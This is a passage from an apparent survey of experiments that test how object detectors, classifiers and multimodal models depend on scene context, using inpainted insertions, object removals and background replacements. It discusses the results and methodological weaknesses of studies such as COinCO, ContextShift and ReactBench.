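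Blending largely resolves the objection about cut edges, but it leaves traces. In *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context*, Yang, Jordan and colleagues (2025) ran four forensic programs on COCO photographs with one generated object each. The best located the generated pixels with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 76.5 out of 100, and the weakest scored 30.7. *DiffusionPrint* (2026) shows one such program marking untouched objects as generated. Forensic programs look for manipulation, so their success doesn't show that the same traces affect an object detector.

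Inpainting also gives the experimenter less control than pasting. The mask is usually larger than the object, so the program redraws some of the background, and the object may fill only part of the mask. More seriously, the generator itself depends on context. It learned by reconstructing real photographs, so it tends to draw things that suit the surroundings. According to COinCO's *Inpainting Procedure Details*, Stable Diffusion 2 succeeded in 89% of attempts to insert an object that suited the scene and 77% of attempts to insert one that didn't. For the newer FLUX-fill, the rates were 75% and 30%. When prompted to replace a doughnut with a zebra, FLUX-fill drew another doughnut. An experimenter who didn't check the picture would wrongly count this as the detector missing a zebra.

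### Strange objects on the road

*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* used inpainting to look for objects that detectors miss. From LostAndFound, a set of street photographs with small obstacles such as toys on the road, the researchers took the 179 pictures with exactly one labelled object of at least 3,000 pixels. They replaced that object 20 times in each picture. Their prompts combined the word "hybrid" with up to four random nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, so many of the results don't resemble any recognizable object. After they removed failed inpaintings by hand, 3,539 pictures remained. For NuImages, a driving dataset, they chose objects from a ChatGPT-written list that included an ostrich and a vacuum cleaner, and ended up with 4,102 pictures.

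Four of the five detectors (Grounding DINO, YOLO-World, MDETR and OmDet-Turbo) accept text prompts, and the fifth is a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. The five prompts were deliberately vague, so a detector only had to detect that something was there. An object counted as missed if no predicted box with a confidence of at least 0.1 had an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. The table gives the LostAndFound results for two of the prompts. "Area" is the area under the precision-recall curve at the 0.5 IoU cutoff, and AP is COCO's average precision metric.

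| Detector and prompt | Real objects missed | Generated objects missed | Area, real / generated | AP, real / generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, "object" | 14% | 16% | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.20 |
| Grounding DINO, "object on the street" | 9% | 26% | 0.36 / 0.34 | 0.23 / 0.08 |
| YOLO-World, "object" | 88% | 89% | 0.12 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.04 |
| YOLO-World, "object on the street" | 26% | 49% | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.09 |
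| OmDet-Turbo, "object" | 15% | 25% | 0.37 / 0.39 | 0.29 / 0.12 |
| OmDet-Turbo, "object on the street" | 30% | 26% | 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| MDETR, "object" | 21% | 38% | 0.21 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| MDETR, "object on the street" | 10% | 31% | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.12 / 0.04 |
| Faster R-CNN, no prompt | 79% | 38% | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.02 / 0.01 |

With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO did about as well on generated objects as on real ones, except that its AP fell from 0.55 to 0.20. The researchers suspect that a lack of photographic realism caused the drop. The ground-truth boxes are a likelier cause, because they still outlined the original objects, whatever shapes the generator drew inside them. When the researchers lowered the IoU cutoff to 0.1, Grounding DINO's area rose from 0.66 to 0.81 on generated objects but only from 0.65 to 0.68 on real ones. Grounding DINO had therefore found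 some of the "missed" objects, but its boxes fitted the original outlines badly.

The prompt's wording often affected detection more than whether the object was real. YOLO-World missed 88% of real objects when prompted with "object", 26% with "object on the street" and 95% with "obstacle on the street".

### Location, object and plain ovals

To see where the misses came from, the researchers made four versions of the LostAndFound set with slightly different generator settings and counted the misses in each scene. The same scenes produced misses each time, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between versions. The correlations with misses on real objects were lower, at 0.44 to 0.61. Each scene had 20 different objects inserted in the same place, one per image, so the scene or the place mattered more than the object.

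To test the effect of location, the researchers then chose some scenes with many misses and some with few, and made 2,000 copies of each, placing a random object in a box of 100 × 130 pixels somewhere on the road in each copy. They mapped recall at every pixel, meaning the share of objects covering that pixel that the detector found. Grounding DINO often missed objects on some patches of road in scenes that had looked easy, and scenes that had looked hard also had patches where it rarely missed them. In a NuImages scene, the misses still clustered when every inserted object was a robot.

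Failed drawings are probably not the whole explanation for the weak patches. A generator that often drew nothing on one patch of road would produce a similar map, and Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) note in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* that inpainting on empty road can leave no object at all. But a missing object would lower recall for every detector in the same place, and the weak patches differed between detectors and between prompts.

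The effect of location is also mixed with that of relative size. The box was the same size everywhere, so an object far up the road was large for its distance and a near one was small. All the objects were also unusual for a street. The maps suggest that it matters little which unusual object appears, but without ordinary cars and pedestrians for comparison, we can't tell from them whether it matters that the object is unusual.

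The control tests used Grounding DINO with the prompt "object on the street". It found 175 of 179 plain white ovals and 162 of 179 grey ones, compared with 74% of the generated objects, but the ovals had the advantage of being fitted to the true boxes. Sharp edges alone were not enough, since the detector found only 1 of 16 patches of road texture copied onto another part of the road. It found nothing in 21 failed inpaintings. These last two samples are small, but they suggest that the detector responds to shapes that contrast with the road rather than to any edited region. A hard outline evidently doesn't prevent a detector from detecting an object, though correctly naming the object, such as a pasted elephant, is a different task.

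### COinCO and its detector check

Yang and colleagues built COinCO, presented at CVPR 2026, by replacing everyday objects in COCO photographs. They picked one object at random in each photograph, masked a slightly enlarged box around it, and used Stable Diffusion to fill the box with an object from a random one of COCO's 80 classes. To help with small objects, they enlarged a crop around the mask before inpainting, then shrank the result and blended it back in. This produced 97,722 usable images.

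Three vision-language models (models that answer questions about images) checked whether each new object's location, size and combination with other objects were plausible. An object that failed any one of these checks counted as out-of-context. The models gave the same label to 73,929 pictures, 64,879 of them out-of-context and 9,050 in-context. Human annotators agreed with 95.1% of these labels in a sample of 1,000.

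Yang and colleagues also needed to know whether the generator had drawn the requested object. People checked 1,000 pictures, and the team compared the results of four detectors with those people's answers. Recall here is the share of successfully drawn objects that the detector found.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8x | 93.78% | 67.86% |
| MMDet | 86.87% | 58.54% |
| YOLOv11x | 94.80% | 50.93% |
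| Grounding DINO | 96.14% | 38.66% |

Detectors missed a third to three fifths of the objects, but the check can't show how many of those misses were due to unusual surroundings. A person may accept a smudged toaster that a detector would miss even on a kitchen counter, and many of the objects are small. The recall figures also combine in-context and out-of-context objects, and there is no matching set of real objects as a baseline. Reporting recall separately for each group, among objects of similar class, size and visual quality, would come much closer to measuring the effect of context.

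### Keeping what a detector accepts

The team used YOLOv8x to filter the generated images. They kept an image if YOLOv8x detected the requested object inside the mask. Otherwise they generated it again, with at most three attempts in total, and discarded it if every attempt failed.

Suppose such a filter accepts 80% of toasters drawn on counters and 50% of toasters drawn on beaches. After up to three independent attempts at each picture, 99% of the counter pictures and 88% of the beach pictures have passed. The dataset still contains many beach toasters, but only ones that the detector can find. The same detector would therefore have 100% recall in both settings, and the original 30-point difference would disappear. Other detectors would probably score higher too, because the filter tends to remove small or blurred objects, which are hard for all of them.

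COinCO's filter was somewhat looser than this. COinCO reports that the later rounds also used a vision-language model, so some objects that YOLOv8x missed may have been kept. Even so, replacing a kite against open sky usually worked, while replacing a refrigerator or an oven in a crowded kitchen often failed. Animals and food succeeded more often as new objects than televisions, couches and sinks did, and large masks worked better than small ones. In crowded kitchens, the generator may draw badly or the detector may miss objects. The filter discards both kinds of failure, but a test of context should keep the second kind.

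Ilyas and colleagues had the same problem using Grounding DINO to check generated objects for a training set. It often missed the new object in the full image, so they ran it on a crop instead and discarded objects it still missed. Cropping removes most of the surroundings, but it also makes the object larger relative to the input, so the improvement doesn't show that context caused the misses. Manual filtering, as in the street-scene study, is slower but doesn't favour objects that a detector already finds.

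### Putting the same car back

Unlike these experiments, a driving experiment by Buburuzan and colleagues measured what happens to the other objects in the picture. They replaced 372 cars and pedestrians in nuScenes, a dataset of camera images and laser scans, with generated versions of the same objects, each based on a photograph from another moment. Then they ran BEVFusion, a detector that uses both camera and laser data.

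Average precision over the edited scenes barely changed, falling from 0.885 to 0.878 for cars and from 0.873 to 0.863 for pedestrians. In the examples shown, the boxes of untouched objects stayed almost identical. For the reinserted objects, confidence scores fell modestly, and the average error in a car's direction rose from about 1 degree to 9.

This is close to the harmless edit that the transplanting study lacked. If generated pixels disturbed detectors wherever they appeared, the neighbouring boxes should have moved. The result also fits the separate-objects hypothesis, but only weakly, because replacing a car with the same car should not change how a detector interprets the scene. The laser data may also have helped keep the neighbouring boxes in place. In one example, the edit slightly altered a car behind the new one without affecting that car's box. Buburuzan suggests this is because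 the program replaced only the laser points inside the inserted object's box.

Testing a camera-only detector on an unexpected object would be harder, but this generator isn't suited to that test. It can fail when the object's location doesn't fit the scene, such as a truck on the pavement, and it drew a brown car when the researchers gave it a picture of a horse.

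## Removing objects from photographs

Removing an object from a photograph leaves the pixels, lighting and positions of the other objects unchanged. This avoids a weakness of pasting, where the inserted object can look wrong. Experimenters can use removal to test whether a model still recognizes a keyboard on a desk after they erase the monitor, and whether it still reports a keyboard after they erase the keyboard.

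*Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* (2019) turns these questions into test rules. A model's result for an object should stay similar after an edit that preserves the object, and should change after an edit that removes it. A model can follow one rule and break the other. For example, a model that reports a keyboard on every desk will still report the keyboard after the monitor is removed, but it will also report one after the keyboard itself is removed.

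### Scoring a keyboard without its monitor

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, removed objects from COCO images. They widened each object's mask slightly, blanked out the region and used an inpainting network to fill the hole with plausible background. They removed only objects that covered less than 30% of the image, because with larger ones the network has to generate most of the picture. As a result, the test never removes the largest pieces of context, such as a person who fills the frame.

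The model under test was an image classifier, which gives one score per class for the whole photograph and draws no boxes. Its mAP on COCO was 0.60. (For a classifier, AP ranks whole photographs, so this number isn't comparable with a detector's.)

Let S(c, I − d) be the classifier's score for class c on photograph I after the removal of object d. A photograph that still contains c should score at least as high for c as the copy without it, whichever other object d is missing:

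S(c, I − d) ≥ S(c, I − c)

Both sides of the inequality come from edited photographs, so both contain texture left by the inpainter. Comparing an edited photograph with an untouched one would not control for this texture.

Shetty and colleagues define two violation rates for each class. The strict rate is the share of photographs containing c in which at least one removal of another object gives a lower score than the removal of c itself. The softer rate uses the average score over those other removals:

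V_min(c) = (photographs where the lowest S(c, I − d) < S(c, I − c)) / (photographs containing c)

V_mean(c) = (photographs where the average S(c, I − d) < S(c, I − c)) / (photographs containing c)

In one of their photographs, the keyboard score was 4.67 after the keyboard was removed and only 1.99 after the monitors were removed. Suppose the desk also held a mouse and a cup, and removing each in turn gave keyboard scores of 6.00 and 6.60. The lowest of the three context scores, 1.99, is below 4.67, so the photograph violates the strict rule. Their average is 4.86, so it satisfies the softer one. If the only other keyboard photograph satisfied both rules, V_min would be 50% and V_mean 0%.

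Averaged over classes, the strict rate was 34% and the softer rate 24%. Random scores would break the strict rule half the time in photographs with one other removable object, and three quarters of the time in photographs with three. The classifier did much better than that overall, but its strict rate for computer mice was 95%, despite an AP of 0.88. Its mouse score evidently depended more on the desk than on the mouse. The strict rate for keyboards was 58%. Zebras, elephants and giraffes had high AP and few violations, which makes sense because they look like nothing else in COCO.

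A violation doesn't show whether the keyboard's score is too low without the monitors or too high without the keyboard. In the desk photograph, the scores exceed 1, so they are presumably the raw numbers that the network later converts into probabilities. The conversion turns 1.99 into 0.88 and 4.67 into 0.99. At a threshold of 0.5, this classifier would correctly report the keyboard when the monitors are removed, but would also report it when the keyboard itself is removed, so the 34% is not a rate of missed objects.

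### Roads without cars

Shetty and colleagues also tested UperNet, a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. They used ADE20k, a dataset of scene photographs, and removed objects belonging to 90 of its 140 classes, leaving out classes such as sky and road, which are usually too large to fill in. A class still in the image counted as affected if the removal changed the IoU between its predicted and human-labelled pixels by at least a set amount.

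Removing cars affected the model's labelling of the road in 21% of photographs and of the sidewalk in 22%. Some other dependencies are harmless. For example, removing a plant affected the labelling of its pot in 50% of cases, often because an empty pot looks like a trash can. The count of affected cases also includes improvements, such as when removing an armchair led the model to label other chairs and sofas more accurately.

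The team then compared unedited photographs with and without cars.

| IoU | 258 photographs with cars | 149 photographs without cars |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Sidewalk | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Inpainting can't explain these gaps, because nobody edited the photographs. But the two groups differ in more than cars, since a street without cars may be a country lane or a pedestrian square, where the boundary between road and sidewalk is harder to see. Retraining UperNet on photographs with objects removed cut the share affected by a removal to 9% for roads and 14% for sidewalks, but raised the scores on photographs without cars only to 0.72 and 0.46. If dependence on cars explained most of the gap, the retraining should probably have closed more of it.

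### Removal tests on detectors

These rates come from a classifier and a segmentation model and may not hold for detectors. A classifier can use a monitor as evidence for a keyboard without locating the keyboard, but a detector must also put a box in the right place. Few researchers have run removal tests on detectors, and each available experiment covers only part of the question.

In the broadest of these experiments, Nemes and Jordan masked objects and found that detection of one class usually depended only weakly on other classes. They made 80 copies of a COCO test set of 5,000 photographs, painted every object of one class grey in each copy, and measured AP for that class and the others. The table shows some results for Faster R-CNN.

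| Class | Normal AP | AP left with people grey | AP left with the class itself grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowboard | 0.305 | 35% | at least 91% |
| Toothbrush | 0.149 | 49% | 60% |
| Cell phone | 0.286 | 65% | 43% |
| Skis | 0.200 | 71% | 76% |
| Frisbee | 0.601 | 84% | 41% |
| Fire hydrant | 0.637 | 98% | 9% |
| Stop sign | 0.615 | 99% | 58% |

Greying out the riders hurt snowboard detection far more than greying out the snowboards. For fire hydrants and stop signs, greying out people made little difference. The classes that depended most on people are mostly thin or small objects that a person holds or stands on, and their AP was already low. Keyboard detection did not depend on the computer here, although keyboards did badly in the classifier test. Greying out laptops raised the keyboard AP of the other detector, YOLOv2, by 9%. Nemes and Jordan suspect that human annotators did not consistently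 label a laptop's keys as a separate keyboard.

Painting an object grey removes it only crudely, because the outline remains. A grey octagon on a pole is still recognizably a stop sign, which is probably why 58% of the AP remained. The last column therefore exaggerates how well the detector does on context alone, which Kayhan and van Gemert tested by hiding the object. The outline of a grey person may also still suggest a rider. But a flat grey shape touching a snowboard could disturb the board's features even if the presence of a person doesn't affect how well the detector finds snowboards.

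Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, removed objects with an image generator instead of painting over them. They had fine-tuned a YOLOv9 detector to find harbor seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. The detector found seals with a confidence above 0.40 in 44 test photographs. In these, they used a segmentation program to outline the detected seals and Stable Diffusion to replace them with ice or water. The detector then detected nothing in 36 of the 44 photographs.

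The paper gives a mean confidence of 0.108 for the eight photographs where detections persisted, which is odd because the cutoff was 0.40. The figure probably counts the other 36 photographs as zeros, in which case the eight averaged about 0.59, well above the cutoff. The remaining detections could be seals that the masks didn't fully cover, seals that the detector had first scored too low to report, or seal-like shapes that the generator drew.

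Ice and water are rarely enough to make this detector report a seal, but they could still raise its confidence when a seal is there. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues therefore go further than the result supports when they conclude that the detector relies on the shape of the seal and not on the background. In some photographs, removing one seal raised the confidence for its neighbour, the opposite of what we would expect if seals served as evidence for other seals.

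The outcome also depended on what the generator drew. When the team prompted it to replace the seals with boats, it removed the seal but drew no boat in 24 of 44 attempts. These 24 amount to a second set of removals, and going by the paper's totals, the detector still reported a seal in 8 of them, nearly twice the rate of the first set.

The DelftBikes dataset, introduced in *Hallucination In Object Detection* (Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert, 2021), contains no generated pixels. It consists of 10,000 photographs of bicycles, many of which lack a part such as a saddle or a wheel. Annotators drew a box for each of 22 parts on every bicycle, guessing the position of any that were missing. The team trained three detectors on the parts that were present, then counted how many missing parts the detectors reported.

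| Detector | Present parts found (IoU 0.5) | Missing parts reported (IoU 0.1) | Missing parts reported (IoU 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 83% | 28% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 90% | 62% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 83% | 64% | about 20% |

These detectors therefore do report objects that are absent, and sometimes put the box where the object should be. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet had similar average precision (AP), so the standard score showed little of the difference between them.

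The rates should be discounted somewhat because "missing" includes parts hidden behind something else. These make up about two fifths of the group, and some were partly visible. Many of the reports may also be low-confidence boxes, which a user would normally discard. The bicycles all stand in much the same pose, so a detector can learn a wheel's usual position in the frame. A bicycle also predicts a wheel much more strongly than a desk predicts a keyboard.

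In *CFCamo*, Li, Yoshie and Ieiri (2026) removed camouflaged targets, such as animals that blend into their surroundings, from 2,352 photographs. They tested Seg-R1-7B, a vision-language model that draws boxes, and explicitly allowed it to answer that nothing was there. On the largest of three test sets, it still drew a box on 38% of the edited photographs, compared with 81% of the originals.

The usual training photographs for this task all contain a target. When Li and colleagues trained their own model only on such photographs, it drew a box on 99.9% of the originals in that test set and abstained on only 1.4% of the edited copies. It scored as well on the standard test as a version also trained on target-free copies. The model had learned that every photograph contains a target. This failure can occur even if the model doesn't link particular animals to particular backgrounds. COCO detectors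 should be less prone to it, since most of their training photographs lack any given class.

### Asking multimodal models about deleted objects

Multimodal (vision-language) models, which answer in words instead of drawing boxes, have also been tested on photographs with deleted objects. *ReactBench* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a task called Relational Erasure, built from Visual Genome, a photograph dataset whose labels include relations between objects. Zhou and colleagues picked pairs of objects that very often occur together, such as a skateboard and its wheels. A multimodal model wrote an instruction for deleting one of the two, an image editor carried it out, and people checked the result. The task has 1,595 edited photographs with 12 questions each. Zhou and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models on it, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial ones.

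| Kind of question | What it asks about a skateboard with no wheels | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | whether there are four wheels underneath | 57.8% |
| Common sense | what is underneath, after a reminder that skateboards have wheels | 69.3% |
| False premise | what the wheels are made of | 55.6% |
| Absurd alternative | whether there are wheels or chicken wings underneath | 31.6% |

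The best model, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, answered 64.5% of the questions correctly, and the weakest, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, answered 29.3%. Asking models to reason step by step helped some and hurt others, including the best model, which fell to 58.9%. Accuracy also varied widely with the question format, averaging 61.5% on yes-or-no questions but only 22.1% on questions that required a short written answer.

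Co-occurrence may not explain every wrong answer, although Zhou and colleagues count them all as hallucinations caused by it. If expectation were the main problem, the reminder about skateboards should have lowered accuracy, yet the questions with that reminder had the highest accuracy. The question about chicken wings invites a choice between two things, so the answer "wheels" may be a response to the wording as much as to the picture. A useful baseline would be the same questions about an absent object that nobody would expect, such as a teapot under the skateboard. Without it, we can't tell how much of the error comes from the skateboard.

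Zhou and colleagues also sorted the errors that models made while reasoning step by step into three causes. In 34.8% of the errors, the model inferred the missing object from the general scene, in 33.2% from an activity that typically involves it, and in 26.9% from the rest of the object, as with the wheels. The remaining 5.1% fitted none of these causes. A language model assigned the labels by reading the written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the answer.

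Driving models gave a very different result. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested three models that write down a reason before they plan a path. They erased the object that each model had named, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new explanations never cited the erased object. However, the team did not ask the models about the object, and they discarded edits that left visible signs of it. Either difference from ReactBench could account for much of the contrast.

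In *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) replaced objects instead of deleting them, for example swapping a blue bus for a yellow taxi. Segmentation models made mistakes more often when asked to segment the bus in the edited picture than when asked to segment a taxi in the original. The researchers attribute this to reliance on context, but the new objects were chosen to resemble the old ones, so the models may instead have confused the two.

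### Shadows, invented objects and empty background

A removed object can leave traces in the photograph. Manalu and colleagues describe a removed car whose taillights still cast a red glare. In ReactBench's skateboard example, the answer key accepts "a slight shadow" as a description of what is under the board, and a model that reports wheels there may be using a real trace of them. Shadows can also affect the first question, since a car's shadow on a road with no car above it is strange.

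Removal tools differ a lot in how well they eliminate shadows, reflections and glare. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three tools on this from 1 to 5. ObjectClear, which can edit beyond the mask, scored 4.67, and the other two scored 3.21 and 3.44. Shetty and colleagues' 2018 network changed only pixels inside a slightly widened mask, so any shadow outside it stayed in the picture.

Inpainters can also cause the opposite problem by adding something. *CrimEdit* (2025) notes that ordinary inpainting models often put unwanted random objects inside the mask, and *ERASCORE* (2026) reports that even strong removal tools such as ObjectClear sometimes add plausible ones. If the tool erases a keyboard and draws another, the experimenter will wrongly count a correct detection of the new keyboard as a false positive. The camouflage test used ObjectClear, so animals added by the tool may account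 for some of the test's 38%. Editors that follow written instructions can also alter the rest of the picture. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) guards against this by requiring enough change inside the target region and very little outside it.

Inpainting also leaves the kind of traces that forensic programs found in COinCO's pictures, and these are harder to check by eye. The natural control is to inpaint a patch of empty background of the same size and shape as the monitor. If the keyboard's score falls as much after this edit as after the monitor is removed, the monitor's absence did not cause the drop. If the score falls only when the monitor is removed, the editing process alone is probably not the cause.

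To check whether inpainting texture caused the changes, Shetty and colleagues flipped the removed object's mask from left to right, so that the network filled a region of the same shape elsewhere in the picture. In their examples, removing a car or a sign changed the segmentation considerably, while the flipped edit left it almost identical. They also point out that most removals had no effect on most classes, which would be surprising if inpainting texture were to blame. Both arguments weaken that explanation, but they give no count for the flipped edit over the whole test set, and the flipped patch may not touch the road at all. Removing an unrelated object from next to the road would be a stricter test.

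The empty-background control matters most when the removed objects differ in size. In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) removed 3,062 objects, one at a time, from street photographs and measured how far a driving model's planned path moved. Removing larger objects tended to move it more. A nearby bus probably matters more than a distant one, but removing it also makes the inpainter redraw far more of the picture. Panda and colleagues attribute the changes to the objects and report no empty-background edits of matching size, which could separate the effect of removing an object from the effect of redrawing the picture.

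A photographer can avoid generated pixels by physically removing the object and taking a second photograph. *ObjectDrop* trains a removal tool on 2,500 pairs of photographs, taken from a tripod before and after someone removed an object. The lighting and everything else stayed almost unchanged. Running a detector on both photographs in each pair would answer the first question without leftover shadows or invented texture, at least for objects that a person can lift.

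## Changing the background behind an unchanged object

Replacing the whole background behind a keyboard removes nearly all the contextual clues to it, whereas removing the monitor beside it takes away only one. The keyboard itself stays almost the same but appears in a different scene. *ObjectCompose* (2024) built an early set of 5,635 images with replaced backgrounds for testing detectors. In ContextShift, Zlotnikov and colleagues also ranked the new backgrounds by how well each suits the object, and they checked their main result on unedited photographs.

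### How ContextShift works

Zlotnikov and colleagues built a dataset of 131,885 images, including some unedited copies, from COCO's 2017 validation set. They used 4,952 of its 5,000 photographs, leaving out 48 that contain no labelled objects. In the simplest edits, they kept every labelled object and replaced all other pixels with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or low-frequency noise, which looks like soft, irregular blotches.

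The natural backgrounds come from Places365, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. To rank them, the team ran YOLO-World, an open-vocabulary detector, on about 1.8 million of the photographs, with COCO's 80 classes as its vocabulary. This produced 4.6 million detections at a confidence threshold of 0.25, from which the team computed an NPMI score for every class with every kind of place. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

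For each object, the program draws one background from each of 30 intervals along this scale, using only photographs with no detectable objects. It trims a pixel from the object's outline, softens the edge, shifts the object's brightness by up to 15% towards that of the new background and blurs the object very slightly. The main test uses 1,079 photographs, each with exactly one labelled object, from 30 classes that include vehicles, animals and furniture. With 30 backgrounds per object, this gives 32,370 composites.

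The team tested two older detectors (Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR) and three recent ones built for speed (YOLO26M, RF-DETR and D-FINE). AP here uses an IoU cutoff of 0.5.

### More missed objects

| Detector | AP on new backgrounds, as a share of original AP | False negatives | False positives | Total predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +152% | −33% | −31% |
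| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26M | 0.93 | +159% | −48% | −36% |

All five detectors missed more objects and reported fewer false positives on natural backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this pattern prediction suppression: the detector fails to detect an object rather than mislabeling it. AP reflects much less of the change. For example, YOLO26M kept 93% of its original AP while its misses more than doubled.

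The rise in misses is stronger evidence than the fall in false positives, which would probably have happened even if the detectors ignored context. An original photograph of a bench may also contain an unlabelled cup, or a bush that looks like a dog, whereas the team chose the new backgrounds because they contain nothing detectable. When the team instead ranked backgrounds by raw counts of how often object and place occur together, total predictions fell by 32% to 39% in all five detectors, although three of the five missed slightly fewer objects than before. Most of the lost predictions can't have been correct detections of the pasted object, which supports this explanation.

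For the same reason, the fall in false positives doesn't rule out misclassification. If a detector labels a pasted bench as a couch, that adds one false positive, but replacing the background may have removed several others.

Plain backgrounds did less harm, raising misses across the five detectors by an average of 13% on solid colours, 20% on gradients and 32% on noise. These figures cover all labelled objects in all 4,952 photographs, so they are better compared with a second natural-background test, which used the same photographs and all 80 classes but scored only one randomly chosen object in each. Misses rose by an average of 46% in that test, ranging from 24% for YOLO26M to 72% for Faster R-CNN. Natural backgrounds still did more harm than plain ones, but the difference is much smaller than the 227% figure suggests.

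On solid-colour backgrounds, YOLO26M did slightly better than on the original images, with 3% fewer misses and 5% higher AP. This is an improvement because it found more of the real objects and reported fewer false ones, although Zlotnikov and colleagues also count it as suppression because total predictions fell. Faster R-CNN missed 43% more objects on the same images, so a plain background can harm some detectors.

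A plain background may do so little damage because it removes the scene without adding anything that could compete with the object, and in these images it also leaves the other labelled objects in place. Image classifiers have also tended to do better on a plain background than on natural ones. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, pasted COCO animals and vehicles, all at one fixed size, onto plain grey and onto eight kinds of natural background. For a group of 20 classifiers, accuracy was lower than on grey in 58 of the 64 combinations of object and background, and at most 1.3 percentage points higher in the other six.

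A detector trained for a single class can be much less sensitive to background changes. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues took the seals from the 44 photographs in their removal test and pasted them into 15 other settings. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of 660 composites, or 6.4%, and confidence fell by 0.031 on average. It missed almost none in offices and cities, but 32% on beaches, 18% in rocky settings and 16% in winter ones. Sand and rock can hide a seal's outline, even though a beach is a more natural place for a seal than an office. Because the detector learned only one class and also labelled some clouds and studio equipment as seals, its low miss rate may partly result from a tendency to label too many things as seals.

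### Why the percentages are so large

A rise of 227% means that misses more than tripled, but the number of missed objects depends on how many the detector missed in the original photographs. If it missed 5 of 100 objects there, it now misses about 16. If it missed 20, it now misses about 65. Photographs with a single labelled object tend to show it large and clear, so detectors miss few of these objects, and a few extra misses are a large percentage increase. In crowded photographs, where detectors miss more objects to begin with, the same number of extra misses would be a smaller percentage increase. This is probably the main reason why the second natural-background test produced rises of 24% to 72% instead of 90% to 227%.

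Zlotnikov and colleagues don't give the starting rates for the main test, but a separate test suggests their size. In that test, a copy of YOLO26M that the team trained itself missed 0.123 objects per unedited photograph. The test must have counted only one object in each photograph, since COCO photographs contain about seven. A 159% rise from that level would take the miss rate from about one in eight to one in three.

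The AP column allows a rougher estimate. If AP fell in proportion to the share of objects found, Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of the objects originally and 15% on the new backgrounds, while Deformable DETR went from 17% to 33%. Deformable DETR would then have lost more objects than Faster R-CNN, even though it had the smallest percentage rise in misses and Faster R-CNN the largest. The table is therefore a poor guide to which detector depends most on context. The true starting rates are probably somewhat higher than these estimates, because fewer false positives also raise AP and hide some of the loss.

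Sampling error also matters more when the starting rate is small. If a detector misses 10% of the objects in 1,079 photographs, the true rate could easily be 8% or 12%, which would considerably change any percentage rise calculated from it.

The team also calculated the percentages by averaging the change along the NPMI scale rather than over images, so each interval counts in proportion to its width, however few combinations of object and place fall in it. In the second test, the most compatible fifth of the composites covers scores from 0.04 to 0.74, more than half of the scale, while the middle fifth covers only −0.11 to −0.05. If the single-object composites have a similar spread, the percentages mostly reflect highly compatible backgrounds.

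The team also ran a control that is a better guide to the effect of a typical unplanned background. They ranked backgrounds by how similar the spelling of the place's name was to that of the object's name, which has nothing to do with the picture, so the backgrounds were effectively random. Misses rose by 40% for Deformable DETR and by up to 126% for Faster R-CNN, with the other three detectors in between.

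The team argues that counting misses separates detectors that look alike on other tests. On COCO-O, which contains paintings, cartoons, sketches and other unusual pictures of COCO classes, all five detectors lost almost exactly half of their mAP. In the second natural-background test, misses rose three times as much for the worst detector as for the best. Different starting rates could again explain part of that spread, but a user who cares about missed objects would still want to know about the difference.

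### No box, or a box with low confidence

When a detector misses a bench, it may have drawn a box with confidence below the threshold or returned no suitable box. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured these two cases separately. They call a box a candidate if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5 and its confidence is at least 0.01, far below any threshold in normal use. The existence rate is the share of objects with at least one candidate. For objects that had a candidate both before and after the edit, they also compared the highest candidate confidence before and after. The table shows the average changes in the second natural-background test.

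| Compatibility of object and background (NPMI) | Change in existence rate | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Least compatible fifth (−0.40 to −0.19) | −22.5% | −3.3% |
| Second fifth (−0.19 to −0.11) | −7.3% | +0.3% |
| Middle fifth (−0.11 to −0.05) | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| Fourth fifth (−0.05 to 0.04) | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| Most compatible fifth (0.04 to 0.74) | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible fifth, many more objects lost their box than kept one with much lower confidence. If 90% of objects had a candidate in the original photographs, about 70% would have one in this fifth. The definition of a candidate doesn't include its class, so a bench labelled as a couch presumably still has one. If so, most of these objects disappeared from the output rather than getting a different label. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 recovered only some of the lost detections.

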